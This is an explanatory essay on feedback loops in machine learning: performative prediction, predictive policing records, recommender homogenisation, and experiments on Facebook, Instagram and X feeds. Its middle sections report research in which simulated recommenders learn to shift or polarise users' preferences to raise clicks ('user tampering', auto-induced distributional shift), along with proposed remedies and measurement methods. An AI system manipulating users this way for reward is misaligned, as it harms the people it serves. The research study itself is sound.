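Ordinary retraining doesn't look for the optimal model, since each round treats the latest data as fixed. To find it, an operator has to try out different models or estimate how the population will respond. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* is the most the error can change per unit of change in the data. In the video example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. Steering matters little where people barely respond to predictions, because the bound shrinks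 in proportion to their sensitivity. If the population in the example were a tenth as sensitive, the gap could be at most 0.05.

Lower error also does not show that people are better off. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it expects to default, which makes default more likely. If default followed the same formula as the video, the most accurate policy would be to treat every applicant as certain to default, which would raise the default rate from 60% to 80%. A real bank would have good reason not to do this because it also cares about losses.

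### Forecasts that undo themselves

Some predictions instead make the predicted outcome less likely. For example, drivers avoid routes with predicted congestion, which makes the prediction less accurate (*Performative Learning Theory*, 2026). Suppose the chance of congestion on a road is 0.8 − 0.5*θ* when the forecast is *θ*. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated retraining gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, overshooting by less each time, and converges to about 0.53. The sensitivity is the same as before, so the theorem still applies, but here the loop reduces congestion from 80% of the time without a forecast to about 53% with one.

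A prediction can be useful because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. *Performative Learning Theory* gives another example, in which a job centre in Bavaria assigns training to unemployed people whom a model rates as at high risk of long-term unemployment. If the training helps, fewer of them will stay unemployed than the model predicted, so the model will look worse to anyone who judges it only by its accuracy.

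Self-correction can also go too far. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher and always 1 if it is lower. On a road, this would mean that all drivers stay away when the forecast is at least 0.5 and take the road otherwise. With each retraining, the forecast then switches between 1 and 0 indefinitely and is completely wrong every time. Real drivers respond at different forecast levels, which makes such extreme swings less likely.

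Traffic is harder to model than the video example. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases in which a prediction changes only the outcome, and only for the person or item it concerns. Car navigation does not straightforwardly fit this description, because each driver's delay also depends on where the software has sent everyone else.

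### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police forces send patrols to those places. The patrols may raise the next count of recorded crime, because officers record offences that nobody would otherwise have noticed, or lower it by deterring crime. In the first case, unlike in the video example, a prediction can change the records without changing how much crime there is.

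Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using police records of drug crime from Oakland, California. They applied an algorithm published by the company PredPol. Like models of earthquake aftershocks, it assumes that each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of further crimes nearby. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a synthetic population matched to the city's demographics. The police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

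Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places to patrol for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. The algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records, so this result involves no feedback. To study feedback, they ran it again and increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever it sent patrols. The forecasts for the targeted places then exceeded those for the rest of the city by a growing margin.

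The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but the 20% was an assumption. It also didn't include deterrence, and no officer in Oakland followed these forecasts. Critics objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. Lum also correctly pointed out that the second simulation doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, though the comparison between racial groups does.

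In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduced the loop to a model they could solve exactly. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both places, so only the number of visits can distort the records.

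If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the records never show this. The long-run division of patrols is random, and with one ball of each colour at the start, every division is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B tends towards 100%. B's crimes enter the records in proportion to both its crime rate and how often the officer already goes there, so a small difference compounds. In the final state, which resembles a performatively stable model, the records show crime only in B because no officer is in A to record any.

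It could take an extremely long time to get there, however. Once the urn is large, the number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls raised to the power 1.1. For B's share of patrols to rise from a half to nine-tenths, the number of A balls would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold. The process is faster when crime rates differ more. It is also faster when the software discards old records, because recent patrols then make up more of the data. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area, although its estimated share of crime justified only 56.7% of them.

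Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on an officer being nearby. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for this case. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, A ends up with 46.4% of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the busier area would get about 60% instead of 56.7%. A force that relies heavily on residents' reports may therefore have a modest error instead of the runaway loop that comes from relying on its own discoveries, provided residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

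Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the records. If the model sends the officer to A 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The chance of adding a record from A is then 0.9 × 0.1 times A's crime rate, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 times B's rate, so the uneven visits cancel out. If the crime rates were equal, the police would discard 82% of their discoveries. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought the average forecast close to the true shares, though individual runs remained noisy. The method needs no access to the software's internal workings, but it corrects only for the number of visits. If officers search harder or make more arrests in one neighbourhood, the records will still be biased.

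### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm of the type PredPol uses chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. Officers didn't know which method had been used. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests over 510 test days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

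They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Arrests inside the boxes about doubled on algorithm days, but more crime also occurred in the boxes the algorithm chose. The ratio of arrests to crimes stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

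These results are good evidence that switching from an analyst to this algorithm did not immediately change who was arrested. But Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show whether the analyst's maps were fair. If both methods sent officers to the same over-policed areas, the trial would find no difference. The arrest data also left out stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

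The trial provides even less evidence about feedback. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which mostly enter the records because victims report them, so the urn model would predict a weak loop. The algorithm and the analysts also took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would probably have affected both methods' choices, and a comparison between days would have missed it. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that pessimism may be warranted if police apply the method to arrests or to offences that officers have discretion to pursue. The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because they concern different kinds of crime and measure different things.

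The results also suggest some deterrence, which the simulations leave out. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

Victims' reports can also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with conventional hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might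 have reversed the result. In some versions the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. A human analyst using a map of last year's crimes can create the same kind of loop, and who is harmed seems to depend on the city and its records.

### Recommenders trained on clicks they caused

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because users can click only on what they see. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose the item with the best combination of appeal and position. Users chose the second-ranked item over the first only if it was at least about 1.7 times as appealing. A click therefore reflected the ranking as well as the user's taste, but the next round of training treated it as evidence of taste alone.

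The researchers compared recommenders trained once with others retrained in every round. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Their benchmark was an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, since people with similar tastes ought to consume some of the same things. After a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing for every method except random recommendation. Users gained no corresponding benefit. Those who got the least value from their recommendations tended to be the most homogenised, probably because the model represented unusual tastes poorly.

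Because tastes were fixed, the simulation shows that retraining can make behaviour more alike without changing what anyone likes. The result depends on users giving a lot of weight to an item's position and on the recommender not correcting for this. When Chaney and colleagues weighted clicks differently to correct for what the recommender had shown, users' behaviour became less alike and they got more value. The test was preliminary, but the correction resembles Ensign and colleagues' remedy for crime records.

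Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of further choices, retraining eight kinds of recommender every month. They varied the share of choices guided by recommendations, from none to all. On Amazon, three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases when recommendations guided every choice rather than none. On Last.fm the largest increase was about 15%, and one method, which suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, slightly reduced the overlap. Last.fm had over six times as many items and fewer users, so listeners had less in common from the start.

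Individual users' consumption also became less varied over the two years, on both sites and with every recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but it happened at every level of reliance on recommendations they tested, including zero. Part of the cause may be their model of unaided choice, which draws 40% of a user's options from generally popular items and another 40% from the user's past choices. The differences between levels of reliance are therefore better evidence about recommenders than the trend over time.

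*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which a better recommender shifted viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. People also watched more and relied more on recommendations. The paper's explanation is that a weak recommender suggests popular titles because it can learn little from each user's limited history, while a better one can match people to less obvious titles. The experiment is much stronger evidence of how real viewers behave than a simulation is, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavier use of recommendations always concentrates consumption.

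*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) grouped the videos in TikTok users' watch histories by content. On a given day, users spent much of their time on a few groups. Over six months, however, their top five groups took up only 22% of their viewing time, because their favourites kept changing. A loop that simply reinforced each user's past clicks would have produced more lasting favourites. Users whose favourites keep changing can still become more alike, though, if they all move through the same subjects.

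The Netflix experiment compared a better recommender with a worse one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. A platform could isolate that effect by freezing the model for one randomly chosen group of users, continuing to retrain it for another on that group's own clicks, and comparing how much users' clicks come to overlap within each group.

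## How recommenders can change their users

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, retraining made users behave more alike even though their tastes were fixed. Real users' tastes can change, and so can the set of people who use a service. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a model's input data that the model's own outputs cause. The first snow changes the input data of a crash-prediction model trained in summer, but that shift isn't auto-induced because it would happen without the model.

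A recommender can shift its data by changing who uses the service, which is called audience selection. Suppose a model predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 60% for the other half, for an average of 75%. If half of the less predictable users leave, average accuracy rises to 80%, although the model is no better and nobody's tastes have changed. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates.

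The other route is a preference shift, in which the same people come to want different things. For example, people who have seen a false news story once tend to find it more believable the next time, so they may also become more interested in similar stories. Either route can raise average accuracy in the same way, so an operator would have to follow individual users over time, including those who leave, to tell the two routes apart.

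### A test in which a worse prediction pays

An incentive to shift the data can exist without affecting what a model learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the training method would not lead a model to act on it, even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. They built two very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal this incentive.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of *y*₂ is always 1. The variance of *y*₁ is normally *σ*², but if the model's last prediction for *y*₂ was above 0.5, *y*₁ is exactly 0. A bad prediction of *y*₂ therefore makes the next *y*₁ trivial to predict.

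A model that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average squared error of *σ*² + 1 per round. If it predicts just over 0.5 for *y*₂, its error on *y*₂ rises from 1 to about 1.25, but its error on *y*₁ disappears from the next round onwards. The worse prediction of *y*₂ therefore lowers the total error per round whenever *σ*² is more than about 0.25. If *σ*² is 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

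Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current numbers, and that calculation doesn't include the effect of predicting *y*₂ on the next *y*₁. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that predict more than 0.5 for *y*₂ get easier numbers and lower errors, so the procedure copies them. Although the measure of success was unchanged, models often failed the test when the population was large, and more frequent copying also led to more failures.

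The second test is a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a model plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the model's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A model that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −0.5, but a model trained only on its immediate reward should defect.

| Training method | Predicting two numbers | Game against past self | With context swapping |
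|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Passed | Passed | Not needed |
| Population-based training | Often failed with large populations | Often failed with large populations | Close to ordinary training in most settings |
| Second learning loop rewarded over several rounds | Not reported | Could fail | Still effective |
| Q-learning on immediate reward | Not reported | Failed in 10 of 30 runs | Passed in every run |

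Q-learning estimates the value of each move from past rewards. A model that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so cooperation can look about as good as defection. These failures occurred only with a particular starting state and one artificial memory, and without them the model always learned to defect. Still, they show that setting a model to count only its immediate reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

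Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the models through separate copies of the environment, so if one model makes the next round easier, a different model benefits. In one setting, with ten models and copying after every step, models still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, and the recommender chose an article for the top position. The user then clicked on an article according to their interests. Seeing the top article always made that type of user more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

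With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

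Context swapping hardly affected the shift here under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences on different copies of the site developed different interests, so a recommender suited to one audience would be moved to another with different interests. Rotating recommenders between real countries or age groups might cause the same problem.

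The simulation shows that a different training method can increase the shift even when the operator still measures only accuracy. It cannot show that real readers change this way, because the researchers wrote both kinds of shift into it.

### Why long-term rewards matter

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn high rewards over time. A common objective is

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

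where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next one and so on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and training is short-sighted, or "myopic".

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing posts. Suppose also that each right-wing post irritates the user enough to raise the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by three percentage points. A recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next click always shows left-wing posts and gets an average of 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over all 30 does better by showing ten right-wing posts first. Those bring only one click on average, but the user then clicks on 70% of the twenty left-wing posts that follow, for a total of 15. If there were only ten recommendations in all, showing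 any right-wing posts would lose more clicks than it gained.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this kind of strategy "user tampering". In their causal diagram of a recommender, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, then to reward. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward through that path. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

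Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with Q-learning, this time including future rewards, on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based loosely on research into polarisation on social media, that posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

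With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the system showed them what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with simulated users who had not been used in training.

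However, tampering earned the system little more reward than a simple strategy of recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with the most successful source. Yet repeated training kept producing the tampering strategy, so a small advantage may be enough for a system to learn it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation was highly abstract and didn't use the deep neural networks common in industry.

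### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before an operator releases it. In their method, a neural network estimates each user's current preferences from records of the items that the user saw and chose. The researchers must assume a formula that turns preferences into choices. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

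The researchers can then simulate the new recommender. They draw a set of recommendations from it, use the network to predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a range of likely future preferences.

Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. Carroll and colleagues don't define harmful shifts. Instead, they name some "safe" ones that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag large departures from them. One crude standard is no change at all from a user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they call a "natural" shift. They measure the distance from a safe path as

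*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe)]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses at time *t*, *u*ₜ describes the user's preferences under the new recommender, and *u*ₜ(safe) describes the preferences the user would have had on the safe path. Each product is the item's value according to the corresponding preferences. *D* is therefore large when users like what they choose only because the recommender has changed their preferences.

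In the experiment, simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those preferences. The table gives the total value of users' choices, judged by three sets of preferences. Higher values are better.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
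| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but it led users to choose items they would have valued negatively by either safe standard. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. Short-sighted training removes the reward for planning such a shift, but recommendations can still change people by accident.

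Adding the two safe standards to the training objective cut the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and greatly improved the other two scores. These figures rely on perfect knowledge of the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues used their estimation method instead, they overestimated the safety of the unpenalised long-term recommender, scoring it 1.28 by initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08. The method still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which long-term training would lead to manipulation, and note that not every real setting will be like this.

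### Russell's predictability claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He said that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell was therefore making a claim about what existing systems have done, as well as what they have an incentive to do.

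Getting more clicks and making users more predictable are different goals. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Raising someone's chance of clicking from 10% to 50% brings five times as many clicks but makes each response as hard to predict as a coin toss. Russell's argument works better if "predictable" means that the recommender can tell which items a person will click on. Carroll and colleagues built a link of this kind into their simulation as an assumption. None of the three simulations tests whether people with extreme views are more predictable.

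The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that current ones did. It argued that random noise, and the larger gains from showing people what they already like, would probably swamp any gain from changing them. Noise is less of an obstacle for a system that learns from hundreds of millions of users, because it can detect small average effects. The argument about larger gains is stronger, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation supports it, because the simple alternative earned similar rewards there.

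There is little direct evidence on whether users become more predictable. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found that researchers had done very little work on predictability in recommender systems. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 new readers of a news service and measured how widely their reading ranged across topics. The average fell from 0.718 to 0.619 in about a month, which fits Russell's claim. But new readers may settle into favourite topics anyway, and the news changes from month to month. The TikTok users whose favourite groups of videos kept changing are evidence against Russell's claim.

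In 2022 Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell's claim is plausible as a warning about long-term training, but it went well beyond the evidence as an account of what recommenders had already done by 2019. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for filter bubbles and rabbit holes as mixed, partly because studies define them differently.

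### Evidence from deployed systems

Google has measured lasting changes in its users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", changes in users' tendency to interact with ads on the search page. The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that these changes depended on the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked on. Users had apparently learned whether the ads were worth their attention, which is hardly manipulation. Better ads were also in Google's long-term interest, so a long-term objective doesn't always reward making users worse off.

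A more recent experiment took place on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the recommender slightly raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

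The campaign backfired. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. Their reactions to the reminders gave the recommender new data, and it then changed their feeds. Topics that tended to appear alongside celebrity content gained a larger share of recommendations. The changes were small but persisted after the campaign. Gaming videos, for instance, rose by about 0.15 percentage points from 3.92% of the feed, a relative increase of about 3.9%.

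Alternatively, the users themselves may have changed. They became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, which could mean either that the recommendations improved or that users wanted to watch more videos. Their use of live streams, which the feed's recommender doesn't select, stayed the same, which is evidence against a growing attachment to the app in general. Luo and colleagues still couldn't rule out a change in users, because it is hard to tell from records of what people saw and watched whether the recommender created a taste or detected one they already had.

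The experiment is strong evidence that a small change to a real recommender can alter behaviour for weeks. It is much weaker evidence for Russell's claim, because employees chose the intervention and nobody measured whether users became more predictable. The recommender had apparently not been using an easy way to increase viewing until a campaign with the opposite aim revealed it, which suggests that the system was not already exploiting every opportunity to influence its users.

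### What platforms disclose

Whether a platform has an incentive to shift users' preferences depends partly on how far into the future its recommender is trained to optimize, and companies publish little about this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* described companies' public documentation of their algorithms as minimal. X's published code is a partial exception. It scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to that post, without counting effects on the user's later behavior. The Chinese video app scores videos in a similar way.

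Some companies have gone further by using reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite work on recommendations at YouTube and Meta, where they say it significantly improved performance in real use. Facebook has also experimented with using it to decide which notifications to send, according to a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post. *RecoMind* (2025) reports growing interest in training recommenders for satisfaction over whole sessions and repeated visits, but describes the switch from ordinary supervised learning as costly and risky. It is therefore unclear how much of what people see today comes from long-term training.

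A short-sighted formula may not stop a recommender from changing its users either. If a company tries two versions of a recommender on separate groups of users for several months and keeps the one with more viewing at the end, it is selecting for long-term results, much as population-based training does. A version that had made its own users easier to please would have an advantage, even if nobody intended this. Randomly reassigning users between the versions every day would remove much of that advantage, for the same reason that context swapping worked in the simple tests, but it would also make long-term harm harder for the company to notice.

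### Which changes are harmful?

People's preferences often change, and often for the better. A music service that introduces someone to jazz has changed that person's taste, and few people would object. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that collision warnings change the data by preventing crashes. They also don't want recommenders to have an incentive to keep preferences fixed, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

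Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering doesn't make this distinction. If a music service learned to play accessible jazz first so that a listener would enjoy harder pieces later, it would count as exploiting user tampering. Carroll and colleagues' measure would probably flag the service too, because the listener would not have valued the harder pieces at the start. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders.

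Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a recommender for the engagement that a model of the user's original preferences would predict. This removes the benefit of changing those preferences, but it isn't a good solution, because someone who later became interested in politics would continue to see very little of it. Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard for how preferences would change naturally, since people normally choose what to read with help from friends, editors and their own searches.

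Clicks and replies are a poor guide to what people want. Someone may reply angrily to more posts every month without wanting to see any of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that infer their wishes from their behaviour. A study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' stated values than posts that matched them. The study didn't follow users over time, so it doesn't show whether their values changed.

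People can also resist these changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on these users' opinions. This defence requires people to notice the drift and dislike its direction. A gradual change that also alters what they consider desirable would be harder to resist, and a later satisfaction survey might not reveal it.

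## What experiments on feeds and search results show about users' opinions

To test whether a feed changes opinions, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them afterwards. The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, from 24 September to 23 December.

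People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil language on Facebook. Yet the surveys showed no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

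Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, which announced the first four papers, reported that none of these changes swayed participants' political beliefs.

A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), tested the effects of misinformation more directly. For half of nearly 16,000 users, the researchers removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. This reduced exposure to those sources by about 70% for three months but did not change any of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims and trust in the media.

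However, the removal changed most people's feeds only slightly. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by a misinformation researcher, puts the removal at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. Nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content went to 23% of Facebook accounts. The heaviest consumers showed no change either, but the estimates for them are less precise. Misleading posts from sources that the fact-checkers had not caught stayed in everyone's feed.

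### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the chronological feed experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed used as the comparison. Bagchi's team estimated from separate Facebook data that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day onwards.

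Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share was about 59, and undoing a 24% drop would raise it to about 78. The ordinary ranking would then still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by about 22% instead of 41%. This correction is rough. The drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, which would make the true correction smaller, but a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the changes' effect, which would make it larger. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

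Twelve of the 63 measures are public through a leaked congressional memo that Jackson, author of *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (2024), helped write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its software's confidence that they were hate speech or incitement, demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, and stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. It withdrew several of the measures at the end of November or in early December, before the experiment finished. Jackson reports that the researchers behind the study stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had warned against simpler readings of their findings. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

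The objection affects the findings about exposure more than those about opinions. The emergency changes probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, yet people's attitudes still did not differ. But the changes may also have made the ranked feed calmer than usual, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

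The experiment is also a poor guide to Instagram today. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, after the experiment but before its publication. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

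### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need the platform's permission to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

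Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. They compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one with people who stayed on the ranked feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

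| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | 95% interval | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Does not hold a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
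| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist's account | +2.3 | −0.1 to 4.8 | −0.7 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change in either experiment, with estimates very close to zero. Seven weeks of the ranked feed therefore changed some people's opinions about current events, but not which party they supported or how they felt about the other one.

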